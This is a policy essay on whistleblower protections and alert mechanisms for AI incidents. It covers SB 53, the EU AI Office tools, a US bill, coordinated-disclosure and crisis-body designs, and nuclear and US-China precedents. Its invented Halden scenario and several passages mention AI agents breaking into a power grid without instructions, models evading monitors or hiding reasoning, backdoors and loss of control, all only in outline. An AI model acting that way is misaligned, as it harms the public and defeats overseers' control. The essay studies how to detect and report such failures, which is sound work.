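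In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises people who file safety reports that it won't ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The promise doesn't cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can also still pursue a mistake it learned about in some other way.

Suppose a pilot descends too early and a controller notices on radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

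1. He did it by accident.
2. The case involves no crime or accident, and does not show that he is unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found him in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
4. He sent NASA a report within ten days of the mistake, or of when he should have noticed it.

In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, which brought the total to more than two million. The FAA says confidentiality has never failed under NASA's management. Between 2014 and 2023 NASA sent 1,556 alert messages, roughly one for every 600 reports. Many concerned small, easily fixed problems. In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a report about two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern near Chicago, and the FAA gave a date by which it would correct them.

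These figures are good evidence that people will report in large numbers when it is safe. They are weaker evidence of courage, because a pilot who reports his own mistake may keep his licence by doing so. Airlines can also forward copies from their own reporting schemes, so the total includes reports first made to employers.

Unlike a pilot who reports his own mistake to ASRS to avoid a fine, an engineer at Halden would fear her manager more than the regulator. ASRS protects people from their employers mainly by concealing who wrote the report, which works when hundreds of crews use the same airport. But perhaps five people read Halden's logs on that Monday, and if an analyst removed every detail that could identify the engineer, the regulator might no longer know which model to ask about. Anonymity is therefore less useful at an AI company, and engineers there must rely more on legal protection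 against dismissal.

### The "right to warn" letter

The argument over whistleblower protection in AI began with a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise a former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign one when he left in 2024, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI backed down after press coverage, while the law offered him little protection.

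In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

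The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and they would support a culture of open criticism. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would not retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets, but they wanted employees to be free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed.

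A company can promise not to retaliate and then dismiss someone for a different stated reason. Sayidali and colleagues give a disputed example from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. That uncertainty could keep some of them quiet.

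### What the law offers now

California and the EU now have channels that cover some AI dangers, and a bill in the US Congress would create federal protection.

| Channel | Who may report | To whom | About what | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | Ban on retaliation, with a right to sue |
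| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | Ban on retaliation, with a right to sue |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the developer | AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act and other harmful practices | Anonymity; since 2 August 2026, an EU ban on retaliation for reports of breaches |
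| EU complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI Office | Breaches involving AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | Confidential handling, but no anonymity |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal authorities, including Congress | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger | Ban on retaliation, if Congress passes it |

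SB 53 went beyond California's earlier law by protecting people who report a danger that breaks no law, but only if they are covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear exactly who qualifies. The term could include anyone whose work touches on safety or information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

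Halden's engineer would probably qualify as a covered employee if her job was to look for dangerous behaviour in the logs. A colleague in the billing department wouldn't, even if he found the break-in while checking why two customers had used so much computing time. To be protected, he would have to report a breach of the law. SB 53 probably didn't require Halden to report the incident, so the company wouldn't have broken that law by staying silent. He could argue that the break-in was a computer crime, but it is unclear who commits that crime when agents act without instructions. People who want to let anyone raise the alarm are thinking of employees like him, and SB 53 gives them the weakest protection.

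Even a covered employee has to judge whether a danger is big enough. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people will stay silent because nobody can estimate casualties or damage for a new kind of risk. It contrasts SB 53 with New York's general whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. SB 53's definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs with a model's help, however large.

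SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or outside firms that test models, although AI companies use both for safety work. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening other safeguards.

One of the law's better features is the internal channel that large developers must give covered employees to report dangers anonymously. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must then update the employee monthly on what it has done and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. A safety manager could still reject a warning, but would find it harder to keep it from the board. Companies must also tell all employees about their rights in writing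 every year.

If a company retaliates, the state's Labor Commissioner can fine it up to $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report an incident. The employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, which is a bigger threat to the company. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Shifting the burden of proof in this way would help in disputes like the one at OpenAI, though only after months in court.

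### Reporting to the AI Office

The EU lets more people report. The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025 that is open to anyone with a professional connection to a developer. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says this includes contractors and suppliers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can file a report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. The AI Office can then ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

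The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool came without automatic protection against retaliation for its first eight months. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. Before then, employees who reported a breach had to rely on confidentiality, unless the same conduct also broke another EU law that the directive covered.

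The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. It also covers relatives who could suffer at work because of a report, which could matter in a field where couples often work at neighbouring companies. But the directive only protects reports of breaches, while the AI Office also welcomes information about other practices that could endanger health or fundamental rights. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may therefore have no protection. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but an EU ban on retaliation would do little to protect her if her American employer fired her.

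The tool works slowly. The AI Office has seven working days to confirm that it has received a report, 14 working days to say whether the case falls within its powers, and normally three months to report on what it has done. If Halden's engineer filed on Monday, she might not learn whether the AI Office could handle her case until Friday of the third week. The same deadlines apply to an emergency and to a complaint about paperwork. They are maximum times, though, and an official who read about agents inside an electricity grid would presumably act sooner.

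The directive does protect an insider who goes public if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public. That is close to what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted. But a court may decide months later that the danger was not imminent enough.

The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, and there is no public count of reports under SB 53 yet. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. A low number will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies deal with problems well internally or that employees don't trust the channel.

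### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill several gaps in California's protections. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover contractors and former employees, and protect them when they report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if no one has broken the law. Grassley's office argues in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from going to the federal government or Congress. The bill offers no money for reporting, unlike the US programme for people who report securities fraud.

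In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the AI whistleblower protection bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. A senator could then reintroduce it, and support from both parties makes that more likely. However, Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship because the Democrats won the Senate in November.

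Insiders may soon have more people in Congress to talk to. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of the House of Representatives have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. Until a federal law protects those contacts, they will be taking a risk whenever they answer the members' questions.

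### Outsiders with evidence

Someone with no connection to the developer has fewer options. Suppose a university researcher discovers that a stranger can prompt Halden's agents to use stolen passwords. She has never worked for Halden, so she probably can't use the EU's whistleblower tool unless she tested the model under a contract.

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the researcher, but she would have to give her name. It also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that has built its own product on Halden's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, but the researcher cannot, even though she may know more about the problem.

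California would accept a report from her but wouldn't have to review it. She could tell Halden, and some large AI companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. That works well if Halden wants to know. If it doesn't, she can publish her findings or try to interest a member of the EU's scientific panel. She has no job at Halden to lose, so whistleblower law gives her little protection. Her main risks are that Halden closes her account or sues her for breaking its terms of use.

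A small change to the EU's rules would close most of this gap. The Commission could accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 from anyone and keep the right to reject weak ones quickly. It might have excluded complaints from the public to avoid being flooded, since millions of people use these models. This is the usual objection to open channels.

### Noise, leaks and grudges

If anyone can report, many people will report things that don't matter. The example of ASRS suggests this is manageable. Its analysts receive about 400 reports every working day, combine those that describe the same event, and send out an alert message for a tiny fraction. The main burden of the rest is the time analysts spend reading them.

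However, NASA's analysts know what a dangerous landing looks like because aviation has had decades to learn. An official reading a report about an AI model that seems to hide its reasoning may be unable to tell whether it is alarming or trivial. A screening time of five working days, which is fine for a badly painted taxiway, is also too slow if AI agents are inside a power grid. NASA does pass on urgent information sooner, but an AI channel would need someone on call to do the same at night.

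Companies can also prevent some unnecessary reports by telling their staff when they have reported an incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who doesn't know her employer has already reported an incident may report it herself.

Leaks are harder to deal with, because an engineer who posts Halden's logs online to prove her point may also show attackers how to get into the grid. A confidential channel reduces this risk by letting her send the logs to officials who know how to protect them. Some risk remains, since some people will distrust any official channel. But a company that blocks the confidential route makes a leak more likely, because it leaves frightened employees with no other way to report the danger.

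Some people will report out of spite, and a few will lie. Lawmakers can deal with this through a good-faith test, which requires that the person honestly believed what she said, or a reasonable-cause test, which requires that someone with the same information could sensibly have believed it. The second is usually fairer to a whistleblower with a grudge because it depends on her evidence rather than her motives. For example, an engineer whom Halden passed over for promotion can still be right about the passwords.

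SB 53 uses both tests, and the Institute for Law & AI has identified a problem with how it combines them. A covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she reports a suspicion in good faith but without reasonable cause, and someone works out who she is, the company may be able to punish her for using a channel she was legally entitled to use. California could fix this by protecting everyone who uses the internal channel in good faith and keeping the reasonable-cause test for reports to outsiders.

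People accused in a report need protection too. NASA deletes their names too, but it can do so because it wants to fix procedures rather than assign blame. An authority investigating Halden needs to know who switched off a safeguard. It can still keep names confidential until it has heard from the accused, and the EU's directive requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports. The main protection is having someone other than the reporter assess the evidence before issuing an alert. A malicious report should then lead to some uncomfortable private inquiries but no public accusation.

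That protection disappears when a warning goes straight to the public.

### The public alarms of September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned in a thread on X, rather than through any of these channels, that AI developers believed their technology could kill everyone. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July similarly claimed that it might already be too late to prevent AI from wiping out humanity.

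Coxon's warning got far more attention than a confidential report would have. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that it added to the alarm about AI as senators negotiated a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Shares in AI companies fell when markets opened the following Monday. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

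It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. Members of Congress had been proposing AI bills since July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, and Reuters linked the fall in share prices to the industry leaders' statements. But two departing employees with no formal role had helped put the subject before the Senate within days, which supporters of open warnings can fairly say no hotline would have done.

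But neither warning included instructions on what to do next, as an alert to change passwords would. Coxon described what his colleagues believed. That is useful to know, and a survey of AI researchers could check it, but it is not evidence that a particular model is dangerous. California's law protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", and the EU's covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. His warning would have fit neither law well, so he had good reason to make it in public.

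On 21 September, the UN panel members who objected to the tone of such warnings were more concerned with evidence. Joelle Barral, the panel's member from Google DeepMind, said scientists should work on separating what they know from what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She has an obvious interest in how people see AI companies, but other members agreed with much of what she said. The investigative journalist Maria Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of the world or as nothing to worry about, when the truth is more complicated. According to The Straits Times, Yoshua Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from that knowledge, which experts still disagree about.

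Bengio had endorsed the "right to warn" letter two years earlier, so he was not telling insiders to keep quiet. His point about shouting was that a louder warning doesn't make the evidence behind it stronger, and Trump's reply had already shown how easily someone can shout back.

To meet Bengio's standard, an insider needs to show evidence, such as test results in which a model evades its monitors. Those results usually belong to her employer. She can express her fears on X without revealing anything confidential, but publishing the results may break the agreement she signed when she joined.

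## The case for a dedicated alert body

She could send the results to a government official instead, but she would first have to find the right one. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI company whose newest model speeds up its research tenfold. Some employees worry about national security, but they don't know whom in government to contact or when anyone there would take them seriously.

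People who want a dedicated alert body think many warnings get lost this way, even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a second invented company, Tarn, finds the same fault in its own agents on the Monday of Halden's break-in. Each company thinks it has an isolated bug, and nobody has the job of comparing the two. A dedicated body would hear from both companies, check their reports and warn whoever could act. Alerts would also be its only job, whereas a regulator or a panel of professors has other work.

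Cybercrime shows how scattered the evidence can be. AI developers can see what attackers ask their models to do, security firms see the attacks, and police forces see the victims. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) launched a network to combine this evidence. In a contribution to it, the police organisation INTERPOL says it is hard to compare trends between countries, and asks for common terms and trusted channels. The network plans to analyse misuse, brief governments and recruit more countries, but not to issue alerts.

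There is even less to build on for biological dangers. According to War on the Rocks, governments and industry have no ready-made mechanism for sharing information about them, whereas such structures are fairly well developed in cybersecurity.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The most detailed design borrows from cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in software often tells the developer privately, sometimes through a coordinating organisation, so that the developer can fix it before attackers hear about it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose treating dangerous abilities of AI models the same way. A "dual-use" capability can do serious harm as well as good, such as finding security holes in the software that runs a power station.

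There are three roles in this design:

- Finders discover the capability. They can be the developer's own staff, outside testers under contract, independent researchers or government evaluators.
- A coordinator, preferably a government office, collects the reports, sorts them by seriousness and passes on the important ones.
- Defenders act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies, and others such as firms that make DNA to order.

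In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead US agency for such threats. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile, the developer tightens its security. Over the following months, the agencies and the developer use the model to find and repair weaknesses in American infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country with a similar model attacks and achieves very little.

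The example shows why someone would report a capability that has harmed nobody, which the incident laws in California and New York mostly don't require. But it is an invented story, and its happy ending depends heavily on the year of warning. The Paris Peace Forum reports that attackers increasingly use AI to turn a published security patch into an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it, within days or even hours. The defenders would also have to persuade thousands of utilities to install the patches.

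The design is also vague about who declares an alert. The coordinator decides which reports to pass on, and CISA decides how alarming they are, but neither has an explicit duty to tell a grid operator to change its passwords that night. This hardly matters when a case develops slowly, because the working group has time to agree on what to say. In Halden's case, the coordinator might assume that CISA was warning the operators while CISA waited for the National Security Council.

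In a short memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, the same researchers, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), estimate that a coordinating office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. Even at the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

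They would put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls and was then receiving developers' reports under an executive order from President Biden. They also considered the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body, partly because it was not a regulator and companies might fear it less. The FAA asked NASA to collect pilots' reports in the 1970s for the same reason.

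O'Brien and colleagues point out that a vague definition of "dual-use capability" could lead companies to report too much or too little. A company that fears punishment for staying silent will report everything, while one that is unsure whether the law protects a particular report may keep it to itself. Many of the experts they interviewed complained, without being asked, that existing definitions were too vague.

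Kraprayoon and colleagues had hoped to build on the reporting duty in Biden's order, though they warned that the next administration might overturn the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty before anyone could try the plan.

### Reports from inside the companies

AI companies often use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, and the law mostly applies at the point of sale. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) extends the finder, coordinator and defender design to these internal systems. The term "macro-prudential" comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to watch for risks building up in many banks at once, in addition to checking whether each bank was sound.

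Finders would report four kinds of problem: dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as theft of a model, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors that change a model's behavior. In the American version, BIS would receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, would assess them. The coordinator would then send each serious report to one of four working groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree beforehand on its first steps, such as cutting a system off from networks, and on when to call in the National Security Council.

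Mehta wants the working groups to be independent of the companies whose reports they receive. But the people who understand the newest models best usually work for those companies, so the groups would include company engineers for limited terms, alongside government evaluators and outside experts. Under Mehta's principle of recusal, an engineer on loan from Halden would have to withdraw from the case if Halden's report reached the loss-of-control group. An engineer from Tarn could presumably stay, although Tarn competes with Halden and might benefit from restrictions on Halden's product. Mehta leaves the detailed recusal rules for later.

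The coordinator would pay special attention to problems that appear at more than one company. A signal is triggered if the same technique for getting around safeguards works on two companies' models within one reporting period, or if several companies cross the same danger threshold at about the same time. This is the best answer to the problem of Halden and Tarn, because neither company could have noticed the pattern alone.

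Mehta also proposes three measurements to help decide how much caution a system needs. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If Halden trained its model with 10^26 operations, and the model scores 0.6 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, its overall score is 10^26 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3 × 10^25. Locking the model in a sealed test environment would cut its reach, and so its overall score, almost to zero. That would understate the risk from a model that might escape. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for very capable models, and would have the coordinator recalculate whenever a company connects a model to new systems.

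The second measurement adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by how independent they are and how much access they have. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, while an hour with an ordinary customer's access counts as a fifth. If Halden's own staff test for 1,000 hours with full access, and their independence weight is 0.3 (an invented figure), they contribute 300 weighted hours. Fully independent outsiders who test for 1,000 hours as ordinary customers contribute 200. Halden could raise the outsiders' contribution to 1,000 by giving them full access.

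A third score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A system with a high potential for damage or a low safety score would face tighter controls, such as more outside audits or limits on the tools it may use.

The proposal is untested, and Mehta calls its access weights placeholders. He also concedes that the scores could make guesses look rigorous and so give false assurance. For alerts, the reporting and the search for patterns matter more than the scores, and a coordinator could begin both without them. It would have to rely on voluntary reports at first, because neither BIS nor CAISI can require companies to report AI incidents or take enforcement action against those that don't. Since 2025 CAISI has also concentrated on standards and innovation.

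### Giving existing institutes a crisis role

Several countries already have a public body that tests advanced AI models, and giving these bodies a new job may be quicker than setting up another office. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), proposes formal crisis mandates for AI safety and security institutes, which now mainly do research and advise. Some institutes already have agreements with leading developers that give them access other public bodies lack.

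Governments would write down the conditions that activate emergency powers, and courts and parliaments would oversee their use. Teams of experts from allied countries would help diagnose the problem, much as the WHO sends specialists to an outbreak. Because China and the United States trust each other so little, Wilkinson and colleagues would start with groups that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States).

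An institute that had tested Halden's model before its release could probably tell within hours whether the break-in was new behaviour. But companies give institutes access partly because the institutes can't punish them. If an institute could shut down their products, developers might share less with it.

Wasil and colleagues propose a new unit within the US government that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate the agencies and alert the president's national security advisers in an emergency. Officials would regularly interview employees at AI companies rather than wait for reports. Auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants, and at least one hotline would have staff trained to recognise an AI emergency. Of these designs, only this one has a clear way to learn from the frightened employees in their scenario, who would probably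 talk to an official who asked them directly.

### A consortium with a halt switch

The most ambitious plan would give one international body control over both alerts and the response to them. Miotti (2025) calls this body the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in *Taking control*, a paper first written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

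Regulators would monitor AI development continuously. If they found that the risk was above an acceptable level or that a catastrophe was imminent, they would issue an alert and halt training or withdraw a model from use. They would also hold drills to measure how long it takes to stop a training run or cut off access to a model. Drills are cheap and would improve any of the other designs, because they could reveal problems such as a missing telephone number before an emergency.

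The rest of the plan would make the consortium the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most powerful systems. Everyone else would have to stay below a cap of 10^24 operations, which companies passed years ago. The cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk and a hundredth of the level in California's law.

A single body with these powers could act faster than a chain of finders, coordinators and defenders. But it would have to issue alerts about its own models, with no competitor or outside developer able to notice if it didn't. Governments would have to trust it more than they have trusted any international organisation.

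### An AI counterpart of the PHEIC

Other proposals would leave AI development where it is and create only the power to declare an emergency. Jon Truby's suggestion of a power like the WHO's is the clearest. The call for an institution to convene states, which António Guterres noted in September, is similar. Both leave the main choices open: who would declare the emergency, which companies or governments would have to supply evidence, and what would change afterwards. Gomez and colleagues have drafted criteria for escalating an incident but have not proposed a body to apply them.

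Governments might not need a treaty to start. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Such procedures would at least settle who contacts whom, but they wouldn't create a legal duty to report incidents to either organisation. The WHO's power is useful because nearly every government has a legal duty to report to it.

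| Design | Notifier | Declarer | Responder | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure (O’Brien and colleagues) | Developers, testers, researchers | Not clearly assigned; the coordinator passes on serious reports | Agencies and companies in working groups | Coordinator's judgement of seriousness |
| Extension to internal systems (Mehta) | The same, about models in use inside companies | Coordinator | Four working groups, with recusal | Seriousness, possible damage, and whether several companies have the same problem |
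| Emergency unit (Wasil and colleagues) | Company staff and resident auditors | The unit | National security advisers and agencies | "Red lines" that the government would set in advance |
| Institutes with crisis mandates (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Developers and allied institutes | Institute or government | Government, with allied experts | Written triggers, under judicial and democratic control |
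| MAGIC (Miotti) | Regulators who monitor developers | Regulators | Regulators and the consortium | Risk above an acceptable level, or imminent catastrophe |
| AI counterpart of the PHEIC | Probably governments | An international official or body | Governments | Not yet written |

### What a country must report after a nuclear accident

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The rest of the world found out two days later, after a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden and Swedish experts worked out that their own reactor was not the source. Soviet television announced the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later.

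The duty to notify falls on the country where the accident happens, or whose companies or citizens are responsible for the facility. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The country must then "forthwith" notify the countries that the release may affect and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety. It can notify the other countries directly or through the IAEA.

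The reporting country's first message gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The country must promptly follow up with further details, including the likely cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings, and what it is doing to protect people nearby. It must also keep these details up to date and answer affected countries' questions as far as it reasonably can. Every country names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open around the clock.

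The agency must immediately pass a notification on to its members and to other countries at risk. Under the convention, the country that had the accident decides whether it deserves an alert, not the agency. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, governments also asked the agency to analyse the available information and predict how an emergency might develop.

An AI treaty could copy several features of this arrangement. The trigger includes releases that are only likely, so nobody has to wait for harm before raising an alert. The first message is short, and governments know whom to call, which is valuable when an emergency happens at night. An AI version might require Halden's home country to warn the two countries where Halden's agents had entered the grid, and to tell a central office, which would warn everyone else that used the same model.

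But the convention relies on governments to report their own embarrassing accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments whether they were the source, and none said they were. Olivier Masson and other scientists later concluded that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so it isn't certain that anyone had a duty to notify. Still, the IAEA, a central office with a contact point in every country, could not find out what had happened.

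Europeans at least knew that something had happened, because radiation drifts over borders and anyone with a detector can measure it. AI incidents often produce no signal that outsiders can detect. From outside, Halden's break-in looked like an ordinary login, and the evidence that it wasn't was on the company's own servers. A government can't report an accident that its own companies haven't mentioned, so an AI convention would need to be backed by a duty on companies to report to their governments. That duty was easier to impose on nuclear plants because governments already licensed and inspected them.

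### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which resembles the convention on a smaller scale. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced the channel on 25 September, at the end of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical, except that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

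Neither statement defines an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views on what should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Halden's break-in would count as an incident on Monday under Triolo's test, but only once the power failed under Chan's.

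The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government could now assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline would let them talk, but it wouldn't by itself make the assurance believable, since a country that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. To be believed, the sender would have to hand over evidence, such as the agents' logs, that its own security services might prefer to withhold.

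Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. The American group under Jay Clayton is still considering whether to recommend such a rule. Until there is one, the person at the American end of the hotline may know only what a company has chosen to tell the government or what newspapers have reported.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that the United States and China had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods of testing models before release. A day before the leaders gathered in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, EconoTimes'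 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working. Two months is not long for rivals to set up a hotline, and they could be settling the details in private. For now, they have only agreed to have an alert system, and no one outside the two governments can say what would trigger it.

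### The UN panel can assess but not alert

The UN's scientific panel on AI seems a natural candidate to issue global alerts, but its remit excludes military uses of AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce one summary report a year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others, and their co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

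None of this includes alerts. The panel has no procedure for declaring an emergency and no right to demand records from companies, and no responder is required to answer it. It can publish shorter briefs, and one that called a danger urgent would certainly attract attention. But its brief after the Hugging Face break-in came out two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. That is quick for a scientific assessment, but an alert would have to come much sooner.

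Governments could expand the panel's mandate to include issuing alerts. That might weaken its standing as a scientific body, because members would have to make quick decisions with incomplete evidence, and governments would lobby them over each one. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the panel review what worked and what didn't after a crisis, which may be a better use of it.

### Rivals with secrets

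All of these designs depend on companies and governments telling a central body things they would rather keep quiet. Kraprayoon and colleagues expect some companies to stay silent because they fear for their trade secrets or think a regulator will use the report against them. Competition law is another worry, since exchanging information about their products can make companies look like a cartel. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest written agreements that limit what the government may do with a report, and legal protection for companies that share safety information with each other.

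Mehta would ask companies for evidence of the danger and the state of their security, but not for model weights, customers' data or commercial secrets. That should be enough for most reports. It works less well for a case like Halden's, where a useful report has to explain how the agents got in, and that explanation is valuable to competitors and hackers.

Unusually, Mehta also treats the government itself as a threat. A coordinator that knows every company's weak points could pass them to the intelligence services, or punish a company that has annoyed the president. To limit this, Mehta wants laws restricting how the data can be used, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, and an expiry date, so that the system ends unless legislators renew it. The expiry date would let legislators close down a coordinator that has become harmful, but also one that they merely find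 inconvenient.

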